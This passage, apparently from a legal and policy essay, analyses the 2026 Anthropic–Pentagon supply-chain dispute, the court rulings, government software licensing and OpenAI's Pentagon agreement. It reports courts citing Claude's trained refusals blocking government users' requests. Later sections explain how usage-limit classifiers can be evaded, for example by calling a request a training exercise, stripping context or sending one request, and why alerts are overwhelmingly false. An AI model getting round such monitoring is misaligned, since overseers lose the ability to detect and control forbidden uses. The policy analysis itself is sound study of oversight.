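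From December to early March, Dario Amodei and Emil Michael traded emails and draft contract language. Amodei defended the limits partly on technical grounds, writing that Claude could not yet run lethal autonomous warfare reliably and that in surveillance it might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. He also argued that surveillance law predates much of what AI now makes possible. He offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

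In a January 9, 2026 memorandum on AI strategy, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made the demand a general rule by ordering the department to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. Under that language, a supplier's usage policy cannot restrict the military more than the law does, and the government's own lawyers initially decide what the law allows. A defensive-only limit is incompatible with this language because the law of war permits attacks on military targets.

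Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said he had many other vendors who had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave the company until 5:00 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, treating it as a danger to national security. Alternatively, he might treat it as essential to national security and invoke the Defense Production Act, a law for directing industry in the interest of national defense, to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

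Amodei refused publicly on February 26. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Pentagon. About an hour later Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation and said that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. He signed the formal papers on March 3. On March 4, the day Anthropic received its notice, Michael wrote to Amodei in an email about the latest contract draft, "I think we are very close here."

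Within hours of Anthropic's break with the Pentagon, OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal, which accepts all lawful purposes but lists some limits. Google reportedly agreed to similar terms in April, and other rivals signed on the Pentagon's terms in May. Anthropic could therefore at most keep its own model out of the uses it objected to, and the Pentagon had less and less reason to compromise.

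### Two laws and two lawsuits

Hegseth had made the two designations under different statutes, and Congress assigned challenges under those statutes to different courts. On March 9, Anthropic sued over one designation in the federal district court in San Francisco and petitioned the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, over the other.

Much of the difference between the results in the San Francisco and Washington cases comes from a few words in the two statutes. The San Francisco case concerned Section 3252 of the military code, which dates from a 2010 effort to keep sabotaged components out of national security systems. It defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a system, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, or "otherwise subvert" it. The Washington case concerned the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Its definition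 has a similar list, but refers to "any person" instead of an adversary and includes "manipulate" as well as sabotage.

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin suspended the government's measures against Anthropic on March 26. But in the D.C. Circuit's *Order* (2026) of April 8, Judges Henderson, Katsas and Rao refused to suspend the designation under the 2018 law while they considered the case. Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* summarizes their reasoning: they weighed a fairly contained financial risk to one company against having judges manage how the Pentagon gets vital AI technology during a war. The judges also doubted how large the financial harm was. A passage reproduced by The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) cites Amodei's statement that the designation would not affect the "vast majority" of customers, and his remark to employees that the public saw Anthropic as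 "the heroes".

### The San Francisco ruling: punishment for speech

On August 27, 2026, Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim. Her main finding was that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism.

The government argued that it had reacted to Anthropic's refusal of a contract term and would have done the same if the company had refused quietly. Lin found that the record suggested otherwise. The restrictions had existed for two years without anyone raising a supply-chain concern, and the private negotiations had stayed respectful throughout. The government threatened a designation only after the dispute reached the press, and it imposed the sanctions the day after Amodei's public statement. Trump and Hegseth attacked the company's rhetoric and ideology in their posts. In the memo that contained the government's entire rationale,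 Michael wrote that the risk had grown because Anthropic was acting in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

The government also told the court that it would have feared a secretly altered model "regardless of DoW's contractual rights". Lin took this as a concession that Anthropic could not have avoided the sanctions by signing.

She also held that the designation did not fit Section 3252, which targets covert acts such as hidden malicious code. She reasoned that openly insisting on a contract term is not sabotage, and that a supplier does not become a potential adversary by asking questions or bargaining stubbornly. Hegseth also skipped required steps. He had to explain to Congress why milder measures would not work, but his letters to the committees did not discuss any. The department's rules required a risk assessment from its intelligence under secretary, but Michael wrote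 it instead, while he was negotiating the contract. The government gave Anthropic no chance to respond before acting, which violated the company's right to due process.

Lin wrote that the Pentagon was free to choose its AI vendor and that her order did not prevent it from lawfully ending its contracts with Anthropic. She did not require it to accept Anthropic's limits or keep buying Claude. Under her ruling, the government may not punish a supplier for arguing publicly for its usage limits, but the supplier can still lose the customer.

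### The D.C. Circuit: "what Anthropic does, not why"

A month later, on September 25, the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation 2–1 in case No. 26-1049. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion, and Judge Neomi Rao joined it. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) gives the fullest account.

Katsas began with the wording of the 2018 law, which covers the risk that any person may manipulate a product so as to "deny" its function. He held that the person needs no bad motive. Anthropic trains Claude to decline certain tasks, and the majority said the law's definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", though it had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions".

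Anthropic's best factual point, that it cannot access a model once the military has installed it, did little to counter this reading. The majority answered that Anthropic shapes the behavior of each new version through training, and that the Pentagon cannot keep using old versions forever. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk label on Anthropic* that the court also noted that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority on the danger of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing important operations to fail.

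Anthropic argued that the Pentagon could have chosen a milder measure. The majority replied that Hegseth could make "a clean break" instead of examining every possible use of Claude by every prime contractor. It held that any failure to warn Anthropic in advance was harmless, because the company received the government's materials on March 19 and responded to them, and Hegseth denied reconsideration on June 3. The majority accepted that the Constitution protects Anthropic's advocacy, but found that the Pentagon excluded the company because it refused a contract term the department considered essential, not because of its advocacy.

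Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. Because the word "manipulate" comes at the end of a list that includes "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", she read it as covering only intentionally subversive and deceptive acts. She did not think Congress meant the law to reach "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government dislikes. She also warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would know that it must agree to the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

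Henderson's reading seems to fit a law about supply-chain security better. Almost every software supplier decides what its product will not do, and on the majority's reading a secretary could treat any of those decisions as a risk if it denied the military a function that the military wanted. But the majority relied on a real difference between the two statutes. Congress wrote "any person" in 2018 where it had earlier written "an adversary", and a court has to give that change some meaning.

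Under the majority's reasoning, the better a provider builds a defensive-only limit into its model, the stronger the Pentagon's legal case for excluding it. Trained refusals are one of the few means of enforcement that still work on an air-gapped network, but the majority described them as manipulation. A limit that exists only on paper is harder to describe that way because it doesn't change the product. The Pentagon can still argue, as it did about Anthropic, that a company might train its views into the next version. At the May hearing, the government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, warned of a "very real prospect of new red lines", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

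### What remains in force

The D.C. Circuit wrote that it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition in Section 3252, so her order and the appeals court's judgment can both stand.

| Measure against Anthropic | What the courts did | Position after both rulings |
|---|---|---|
| Designation under Section 3252 | San Francisco court struck it down | Not in force |
| Trump's order to all federal agencies | San Francisco court blocked agencies from carrying it out | Civilian agencies may use Claude |
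| Hegseth's ban on any business between military contractors and Anthropic | San Francisco court struck it down; the government conceded that no statute allowed it | Contractors may use Claude in work unrelated to the Pentagon |
| Exclusion under the 2018 law | D.C. Circuit upheld it | Claude stays out of Pentagon systems, including those that contractors supply |

The two courts' free speech rulings are harder to reconcile. Both designations grew out of the same dispute in the same week, yet Lin found direct evidence of retaliation and the appeals court found no causal link. This may be partly because Lin was also judging the ban on all business with Anthropic, which a disagreement over a contract term could not explain. The appeals court considered only the narrower exclusion, which is closer to an ordinary decision not to buy. Still, Michael's memo complained at length about the company's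 public statements, which the majority's account does not easily explain.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive. It also argues that an American company now gets less procedural protection than alleged foreign terrorist organizations, which courts have said must normally receive advance notice. The case was still open in mid-November, with no settlement. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to take the case, because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. If it does, the majority's definition of "manipulate"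 may not last.

Anthropic told the San Francisco court that the full set of sanctions would cost it half to all of its revenue from defense contractors and other Pentagon-related clients, and cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. The agreement it was defending was worth at most $200 million. The company could afford to refuse partly because the courts blocked the widest measures and partly because most of its business came from other clients. In November it raised about $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record, according to the Associated Press article *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*. A smaller company that sold mainly to defense contractors would probably have had to sign.

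### When a software license binds the government

Anthropic and the Pentagon fought over whether the limits would stay in the contract. If the limits had stayed and a military unit had broken them, Anthropic would have had to rely on the ordinary law of government software licenses.

Federal procurement rules require agencies to buy commercial software under the seller's customary public license, unless its terms conflict with federal law or do not meet the agency's needs. Under the Pentagon's supplement to those rules, the government gets only the rights specified in the license. A rule against using a model to select targets can therefore bind the Pentagon if it is in the license the Pentagon accepted.

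There are several exceptions. An agency can say that the standard license does not meet its needs and negotiate another, as the January memorandum requires for AI. Some common license terms also have no effect on the government. For example, an agency generally cannot promise to cover a supplier's unlimited future losses, because federal law forbids it to commit money that Congress has not provided. And only an official with contracting authority can accept terms on the government's behalf, so an analyst who clicks "I agree" probably does not bind the Pentagon.

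Enforcement also depends on whether the limit is part of the license's scope or a separate promise. A customer that makes copies outside the license infringes the copyright, but one that uses a properly licensed copy for a forbidden purpose may have broken only a contract. In a 2010 case about a program that played *World of Warcraft* automatically, a federal appeals court in California held that breaking a license term is infringement only if the term is a condition of the license and the breach involves one of the copyright owner's exclusive rights, such as copying. An officer who asks an installed copy of Claude to pick a target makes no obvious new copy of the model, so Anthropic would probably have a contract claim and perhaps nothing more. It is also unsettled whether copyright protects the numbers that make up a trained model.

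### What termination and damages achieve

A private licensor that discovers a breach can often end the license and cut the customer off. Government contractors usually have to keep performing during a dispute, and the General Services Administration's (GSA) standard clause for commercial software explicitly bars a supplier from suspending or revoking the government's rights on its own. A provider can negotiate a right to terminate in an agreement outside these rules, but an installed model keeps working after the right to use it ends.

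Damages for breach of contract compensate a supplier for what it lost. If the military has paid for a model and uses it to plan a forbidden air strike, the provider has lost almost nothing that a court can quantify. Its employees may resign and its reputation may suffer, but courts seldom award much for harms that are hard to measure. The contract could fix the damages for each breach in advance, but a court would enforce that amount only if it were a reasonable estimate of the loss. A provider would want the amount to deter the customer, and a court would not enforce a penalty set for that purpose.

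The provider must also prove the breach, and the evidence may be secret. In *General Dynamics v. United States* (2011), the government claimed that contractors had defaulted on a canceled stealth aircraft, but the courts could not examine the contractors' defense without exposing military secrets. The Supreme Court left both sides where they had been before the lawsuit. A provider that sued over a classified strike that had already happened might likewise be left without a remedy.

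### The Navy's extra copies

*Bitmanagement v. United States* shows how much a supplier may get when the government plainly breaks a software license. Bitmanagement, a German company, made a program for viewing 3D models. The US Navy bought 119 licenses through a reseller and then wanted to install the program across its network. Bitmanagement allowed this on the understanding that a tracking program would limit how many people used it at once. Starting in 2013, the Navy copied the program onto hundreds of thousands of computers but did not use the tracker as agreed.

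Bitmanagement sued in 2016. The trial court ruled for the Navy, finding that the company's conduct had given the Navy an implied license to make the copies. In 2021 the Federal Circuit, the appeals court for such claims, agreed that the license existed but held that it depended on the tracking. The Navy had infringed the copyright by ignoring that condition.

Bitmanagement asked for $200 for each of 429,604 copies, or about $86 million. The trial court instead based the award on what the two sides would have agreed to in a negotiation before the copying began. It concluded that the Navy would have paid for people using the program, not for copies that nobody opened. It therefore allowed $350 for each of 100 simultaneous-use licenses ($35,000) and $200 for each of 597 individual users ($119,400). The total was $154,400, or about 36 cents per copy. The Federal Circuit upheld the award in January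 2025, more than eight years after the company sued.

Bitmanagement had several advantages that an AI provider would lack. Secrecy did not prevent anyone from counting the copies on the Navy's network, the condition the Navy broke concerned copying itself, and the product had a market price. A provider with a defensive-only limit would be seeking damages for a use it would not have sold at any price. A court that based damages on a hypothetical negotiation would still have to set a figure, and the Pentagon might well argue for the price rivals charge for a model without the limit. That would be a small added expense for the Pentagon, and it would in effect buy the permission the provider had refused to give.

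### Why an injunction is hard to get

A provider that objects to air strikes wants a court to stop them, or at least to stop the military from using its model to plan them. If the provider sues for copyright infringement, 28 U.S.C. § 1498 rules out such an order. A copyright owner whose work the government infringes can sue only for "reasonable and entire compensation", in the Court of Federal Claims. Congress passed the law for patents in 1910 and extended it to copyrights in 1960. It amounts to a compulsory license, because the government can keep using the work and pay afterwards.

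The same statute protects a contractor that infringes while working for the government with its authorization or consent. If an integrator copies a model into a strike system on the Pentagon's instructions, the provider may therefore have to sue the government in the Court of Federal Claims instead of suing the integrator.

A claim for breach of contract would have much the same result. The laws that allow suits over federal contracts mostly provide money as the remedy, and ordinary federal courts have generally refused to order the government to perform a contract. Judge Lin's injunction is consistent with this, because she ordered agencies to stop punishing Anthropic, which is a constitutional matter, and did not order anyone to use Claude in a particular way.

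A court with the power to issue an injunction still weighs the public interest before issuing one. In *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), the Supreme Court lifted restrictions on the Navy's use of sonar in training because it judged that realistic training mattered more than the possible harm to whales and to the people who study them. A provider asking a judge to interrupt targeting during a war would have a much harder case.

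### How terms reach contractors, or fail to

The government can pass terms down a chain of contractors more easily than a supplier can pass them up. When the Pentagon requires "any lawful use", its prime contractor has to obtain matching rights from its suppliers to deliver what it has promised. A provider's limit binds the integrator that signed it, but it binds the military only if the integrator writes it into its own government contract, which the integrator has little reason to do.

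Courts sometimes fill such a gap. Bitmanagement had sold through a reseller and had no written contract with the Navy, but the judges inferred a license, including its condition, from their dealings with each other. In 2024 the Federal Circuit ruled that a contract appeals board had the power to hear a claim by the software company Avue that its license terms had become part of a reseller's contract with a federal agency. The court did not decide whether Avue was right. A provider could avoid years of argument over whether its terms apply by requiring the integrator to attach the usage limits to the government contract and show the provider the signed page.

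The provider can also sue the integrator. If Palantir promised not to connect Claude to a particular system and then connected it, Anthropic could bring an ordinary contract claim. Because Palantir is a private company, the limits on suing the government would not automatically apply. This is probably a provider's strongest legal position in the chain. But the integrator might argue that the Pentagon ordered the change, the proof might be classified, and the provider would be suing the company through which it reaches its largest government customers.

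### Who should decide

The legal dispute reflects a disagreement over whether a company should have any say in how an elected government fights. The D.C. Circuit majority wrote that "it is the President and the Secretary of War who must determine" how to balance the risks. Voters can remove a president but not the head of an AI company. Commanders also need to know that a model they rely on will work, and a supplier's restrictions, or uncertainty about them, may lead to deaths. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, makes this argument for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank allied with Trump. He accepts that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but objects to a "mission-critical" vendor keeping control over lawful military uses.

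The opposing argument starts from a supplier's freedom not to sell. An engineer, or a company of engineers, may refuse to design bombs without taking any decision away from the government. Amodei acknowledged in February that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions. A supplier may also know things about its product that the customer does not, and Amodei presented the limit on autonomous weapons in those terms. A manufacturer that says its helicopter cannot fly safely in ice is not taking over anyone's command. The argument also has support outside Silicon Valley, including from former service secretaries and retired senior officers who filed a brief on Anthropic's side.

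The two sides agree on more than their rhetoric suggests. Thayer grants that a company may decline to sell, and Amodei was willing to help the Pentagon replace Claude. They disagree about whether a supplier may sell for some purposes and not others. The answer depends largely on whether another supplier can fill the gap, as with OpenAI's argument from democracy, and on whether the seller stated its limit before the sale. In February 2026 Anthropic's limits were old and openly stated, and Hegseth himself said he had many other vendors. But replacing Claude on classified networks was slow, so the Pentagon had some reason to worry about depending on one company. That was a reason to arrange for a second supplier, which it did, but not to forbid every defense contractor from dealing with Anthropic.

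A defensive-only limit would make this middle ground harder to maintain than Anthropic's two red lines did. It would exclude much of what an army does in a war, so an army could not build its general planning around a model with that limit. The limit makes more sense in a product with a narrow purpose, such as drone defense, which the military could buy and replace separately. The buyer would then know about the limit in advance, rather than discovering it at the last minute while planning an air strike.

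The Defense Production Act already lets the president require unwilling companies to accept defense orders and fill them first. Whether it could force a company to supply a model without its usual restrictions is untested, and Hegseth threatened to use it but never did. Using it would at least have made the government say openly that it needed Claude, instead of calling the company a saboteur.

Two proposals from March 2026 would settle the question in opposite ways. The GSA, which runs the contracts through which many agencies buy software, proposed a clause giving the government the right to use an AI system for any lawful purpose and barring the system from refusing work because of the supplier's own policies. The clause would extend the Pentagon's rule to much of the civilian government. In the Senate, Elissa Slotkin of Michigan introduced the AI Guardrails Act, which would restrict autonomous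 killing without human authorization and the use of AI for mass surveillance of Americans. The bill would turn limits like Anthropic's into law, so contracts allowing "any lawful use" would be subject to them. Inspectors general, courts and Congress would then be responsible for enforcement, and they can demand classified records that a supplier never sees. But the bill would not limit the military to defense, and it is hard to imagine Congress passing one that would.

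## OpenAI's Pentagon agreement: cloud access, classifiers and cleared staff

On February 27, 2026, hours after the Pentagon broke with Anthropic, OpenAI agreed to supply its models for the department's classified networks. OpenAI says it can enforce its limits because it controls the safeguards around the model. This is probably the strongest public claim any AI company has made for technical enforcement. The agreement has no defensive-only limit, only OpenAI's red lines on domestic surveillance, autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions. But a provider that could detect and stop those uses might also be able to detect and stop the use of its models in attacks.

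### What OpenAI controls

OpenAI says its models run only in the cloud, never on "edge devices" such as a computer aboard a drone. OpenAI operates the safety stack and decides what it contains. The company can run and update classifiers, which it says will let it "independently verify that these red lines are not crossed". Engineers with security clearances help the government use the system, and cleared safety researchers are to be "in the loop".

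If the arrangement works as described, OpenAI has the access Anthropic told the courts it lacked. Tillipman (2026) argues that this control may constrain the Pentagon more than the contract terms Anthropic wanted. A classifier can block a request before the model answers it, whereas a contract term gives the provider a legal claim after a breach. Dario Amodei, whose company, Anthropic, had just lost the Pentagon's business, called OpenAI's contract "80% safety theater" in a leaked memo, according to The Decoder's *Eight tech giants sign Pentagon deals to build an AI-first fighting force*.

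Cloud access alone does not let a provider control how its models are used. Claude ran in Amazon's cloud, and Anthropic could not read the prompts. Control depends more on who operates the safeguards and who may see the requests. Sriram reported for Reuters that in March 2026 OpenAI also agreed to sell its models to defense agencies through Amazon, for both classified and unclassified work. It is unclear whether OpenAI runs its own classifiers on Amazon's classified servers.

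Outsiders have misjudged safeguards on these networks before. *A Tale of Three Contracts*, by the blogger thezvi, said Claude Gov had classifiers that could refuse requests and engineers who could monitor queries. The court record later contradicted both points. OpenAI's description of its system may be accurate, but the company has not published enough for outsiders to check it.

### What the published clauses allow

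OpenAI has released extracts from the contract but not the full text. The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings* (2026) reported that Katrina Mulligan, who leads OpenAI's national security work, told one critic she was not obligated to share contract language. The extracts begin by allowing the Pentagon to use the system for "all lawful purposes". OpenAI's first Pentagon agreement was stricter. When OpenAI announced it in June 2025, the company said every use had to be consistent with its own usage policies.

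The weapons clause prohibits using the system to "independently direct autonomous weapons" only "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control", so it does not apply where no rule requires that control. The limit on high-stakes decisions similarly covers only decisions that existing rules reserve for a human.

The most relevant rule is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, which requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* explains that this standard does not require an operator to be in constant control, and that American diplomats have described it as deliberately vague. When the Pentagon revised the rule in 2023, Michael Horowitz, the official in charge, told reporters that the directive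 "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", Breaking Defense reported.

A government lawyer could therefore argue that the directive requires judgment rather than control, so the weapons clause almost never applies. A court might reject that argument because it would make the clause nearly pointless, but the Pentagon would act on its own reading before a court ruled.

OpenAI and the Pentagon revised the surveillance terms within days, after a user boycott and an open letter from hundreds of OpenAI and Google employees. Under the new language, the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance" of Americans, including through personal data bought from companies. The Pentagon also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use the service without a new agreement. On March 3, Axios reported that the two sides had agreed on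 the new language but had not signed it.

Brad Carson, a former Army general counsel who co-founded a political group that Anthropic partly funds, doubted that the Pentagon would regard AI-generated dossiers on citizens as "surveillance." But he thought the new language would improve on current law if the Pentagon applied it in good faith. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI also welcomed the change, but pointed out that it did not address autonomous weapons, according to Fortune (2026).

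### Does the contract freeze today's rules?

OpenAI says the contract refers to laws and policies "as they exist today", so the Pentagon could not loosen the limits by changing its own rules. The published wording supports this only in part. One sentence cites the January 25, 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, but that sentence is about testing AI in weapons. The sentence on human control has no date, and neither does the general reference to "applicable law". The surveillance clauses contain years, as in "FISA Act of 1978", but those years are part of the laws' names and don't specify a version. Congress has amended that act many times since 1978.

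An OpenAI official said the company had intended "all lawful use" to mean uses that were lawful at the time of signing. Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use*, a guest post by anonymous writers who consulted an expert in national security law, calls this a highly unusual interpretation. A contract can tie its terms to the law as of a certain date, but its drafters would normally say so explicitly. OpenAI's contract may do this in a part that the company has not published.

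The question could soon matter in practice, because in 2026 the White House ordered the Pentagon to review and update the directive within 90 days. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a defense bill that emphasizes human judgment but largely endorses lethal autonomous weapons (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*). The bill would put some of the directive's testing rules into law without specifying what human judgment must involve (NOTUS, *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*).

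If the Pentagon weakened the directive, OpenAI could insist on the 2023 version, and the Pentagon could reply that the contract allows "all lawful purposes". Even if OpenAI won, it would only preserve the 2023 standard, which is vague.

### Weapons and targeting run from a data center

OpenAI also argues that fully autonomous weapons would need a model on the device, which its agreement rules out. Astral Codex Ten objects that an AI in the cloud could steer a weapon just as a human pilot steers a drone from another continent.

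The objection is technically correct, though there are practical reasons to doubt that the Pentagon would use OpenAI's models this way. In *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend* (2026), OpenAI researcher Boaz Barak, writing in a personal capacity, considers a large general-purpose model a very poor choice for directing a weapon. He adds that militaries want autonomous drones mainly because they can keep operating when an enemy jams their radio links, which a drone that depends on a data center cannot do. But a missile launcher connected by cable would not have that problem, so keeping the model in the cloud makes some autonomous weapons impractical without ruling them all out.

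Neither the cloud restriction nor the weapons clause prevents the Pentagon from using the model for targeting support. A planner who wants a list of vehicles ranked by importance can wait a few seconds for an answer from a data center, and an officer can still approve each strike. Barak acknowledges that OpenAI's models may eventually help people select targets, and says the company must first test them very extensively for safety and reliability. Freezing the directive would do little to prevent this use either, because its definitions concern weapon systems, while AI in the war on Iran has also supported steps before anyone aims a weapon.

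Cloud access could still help a provider that did want to prohibit such work, because requests for target rankings would pass through the safety stack, where a classifier could screen for them.

### What a classifier can tell from text

A classifier can read the request, the model's answer and any standing instructions an integrator has attached. It can often identify the subject and the task requested. If OpenAI had approved an account only for tracking drones near a base, a classifier could flag a list of fuel trucks in another province. It could also distinguish a request for a summary from a request to assign bombs.

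A classifier, like a trained refusal, cannot take account of what people do with the answer. A user who asks which of eight vehicles to deal with first might be choosing a target or clearing wrecks from a road. If the user adds that this is a training exercise, the classifier has no independent way to check. An integrator's software may also leave out details the classifier needs for ordinary technical reasons, sending "track 14" with a speed and a heading instead of "fuel truck".

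Barak argues that safeguards against mass surveillance need not be perfect, because surveilling a whole population takes so many requests that anyone evading the safeguards would have to succeed repeatedly without being noticed. A commenter on his essay replied that surveillance might look like ordinary data analysis and be objectionable only in aggregate. Barak agreed that detecting it would require different methods from those used for bioweapons or hacking. He was also glad that OpenAI was not yet working with the intelligence agencies, where forbidden and permitted work might be harder to tell apart.

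His argument is less reassuring for a defensive-only limit, because a military could choose a building to bomb by sending a model a single request, and the classifier would have only one chance to catch it.

### A million requests a day

Even an accurate classifier produces mostly false alarms when forbidden requests are rare. Suppose the Pentagon sends 1 million requests a day, 0.1% of which are forbidden, and the classifier catches 95% of the forbidden requests but wrongly flags 2% of the permitted ones. These figures are invented because OpenAI has not published any for its classified service.

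| | Forbidden requests | Permitted requests |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 |
| Flagged | 950 | 19,980 |
| Not flagged | 50 | 979,020 |

Only 950 of the classifier's 20,930 alerts, or about 4.5%, are real. There are 999 permitted requests for every forbidden one, so wrongly flagging 2% of the permitted ones produces far more alerts than there are forbidden requests. For half of the alerts to be real, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 2% to about 0.1%.

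OpenAI could block every flagged request automatically, but that would also block almost 20,000 permitted requests a day. If people reviewed the alerts instead, at five minutes each, the work would take about 1,744 hours a day, or 218 people working eight-hour shifts without a break.

A second, slower classifier could check the alerts before a person does. If it kept 90% of the real alerts and dismissed 95% of the false ones, 855 real and 999 false alerts would remain. About 46% would be real, and about 20 people could review them. This estimate is optimistic because both classifiers read the same text. If the first misclassifies a request to rank vehicles because the request contains no evidence of its purpose, the second probably will too.

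OpenAI could also compare the number of alerts each account produces. If a targeting system sent all 1,000 forbidden requests from one account, it would produce about 950 alerts, while an ordinary account of the same size would produce about 20, and staff would easily notice the difference. This would be a good way to catch a drone-defense system that the military had converted to planning strikes, but not an officer who made a single forbidden request among many permitted ones.

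To compare accounts, OpenAI must keep some record of what each one has done. Commenters on Barak's essay assumed that the Pentagon would have "zero data retention", an arrangement in which the provider does not store requests after answering them. Barak did not confirm this, but replied that such issues were "real but not new to us". OpenAI could perhaps keep only the number of alerts per account. Reviewers would then know which accounts to review, but would have no requests to read.

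### Who would review the alerts

A reviewer would need a security clearance and often permission to see the particular program, and the government grants both. OpenAI has not announced how many of its cleared employees would serve as reviewers.

OpenAI's engineers may be close to military operations. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* describes a contract document dated February 27, under which they help government employees install and use the system. The document also lets them work in "warfighting support settings", including the combatant commands that run American wars. An engineer working near the planners might learn what an officer did with the model's answer, which a classifier couldn't detect. But the engineer's job is to make the system useful, and they may not be allowed to tell managers without clearances about a breach. The expert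 Astral Codex Ten consulted doubted that the Pentagon would keep OpenAI's staff meaningfully involved in sensitive work.

The Pentagon could review the alerts itself, but it would then be enforcing its supplier's rules on itself. OpenAI's leaders have been cautious about claiming authority over the military. In March, Sam Altman told employees, "You do not get to make operational decisions." He also said Hegseth would have final authority over how the Pentagon used the technology, according to a CNBC report that The Intercept cited.

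In August, OpenAI's *Strengthening democratic oversight in national security* (2026) said that the company "does not perform an oversight role over the government, nor should it". OpenAI offered public oversight bodies $5 million in training, technical support and credits, and promised to test tools for examining records of AI-assisted decisions. The oversight bodies would control the evidence and findings, and OpenAI would not receive them.

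This division of work is reasonable because public inspectors have legal powers that a supplier lacks, but it is harder to reconcile with OpenAI's February promise to verify its red lines independently. OpenAI can check requests against its own contract without overseeing the government in general. To find out whether a suspicious request led to a forbidden use, however, it would often need the evidence it proposes to leave with the inspectors.

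### If a classifier blocks a lawful request

OpenAI's safeguards add to the law only if they can block lawful uses. Astral Codex Ten considers this the only way the safeguards might enforce the red lines, and asks why OpenAI has not published the part of the agreement that guarantees this power. OpenAI says it has "full discretion" over the safety stack, but the clauses it has released do not mention that right. In his January memorandum, Hegseth also tells the department to use models "free from usage policy constraints" that may limit lawful military applications.

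Tillipman thinks the government accepted OpenAI's structure because it removed the risk of a supplier disabling the model during an operation. But if OpenAI can update classifiers on the live system to block requests, it still has the means to disable the model. Either the Pentagon has accepted this risk, or its understanding of the agreement differs from OpenAI's, or the unpublished terms restrict what the classifiers may block.

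The D.C. Circuit ruled that Anthropic's trained refusals could deny the Pentagon a function. This makes OpenAI's position more awkward, because OpenAI can block requests during an operation, which fits that description even better. OpenAI's best protection may be that the Pentagon agreed to the safety stack, if the contract includes it.

### The contract records released in September 2026

In September 2026, The Intercept published findings from more than 400 pages of Pentagon contract records, many of them heavily redacted. The Intercept had sued for the records under the Freedom of Information Act with help from Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology. They cover the July 2025 agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, and later amendments.

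All four companies agreed to build prototypes that would improve "military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making". They were to refine their models for intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and autonomous systems, take part in simulated scenarios with the Pentagon, and forecast the risks of future models. In return, the Pentagon could brief them on its missions and its plans for adopting AI.

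These exchanges let a provider learn about planned uses without reading the requests. If the Pentagon explains how it plans to use a model, the provider can learn before delivery that a system for defending bases is meant to help plan strikes later. But the briefings cover only what the Pentagon chooses to disclose. The contracts also do not suggest that the companies were trying to avoid offensive uses, since "warfighting" was among the intended applications.

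OpenAI's February amendment contains a section called "System Oversight", which the government redacted completely. The section may set out the company's rights over the safety stack or describe how the Pentagon supervises the system. The records released for Google and xAI contain no such section, but The Intercept was still waiting for the documents on those companies' classified deployments.

The records also started the dispute over whether OpenAI had promised a model with "minimal refusal rates". The phrase comes from P00003, a document that expanded the 2025 agreement. It defines "OpenAI Mission Models" as models "designed for national security use cases and have minimal refusal rates", and lists testing and refining them among OpenAI's deliverables. Biddle reports that OpenAI and the government signed a separate page on February 6 accepting a version of P00003.

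OpenAI says it rejected the phrase before signing. That could be true, because the signature page shows that OpenAI accepted P00003 but does not show which wording it accepted. However, The Intercept had requested only final documents, and none of the released ones was marked as a draft.

After the government's lawyer withdrew the initial confirmation that this was the signed version, a Pentagon official, Trevor Tiedeman, promised a full account of the mistake and then stopped replying. Days later the lawyer said the document was not the final version and the government would provide the "correct document", but gave no date. A Pentagon spokesperson said the phrase does not appear in any "active" contract with OpenAI. That denial is narrower than OpenAI's, because it would also be true if the parties had signed the clause and later replaced it. The correct document does not appear to have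 become public. The February 27 amendment has a section with the same heading about Mission Models, but the government redacted its text.

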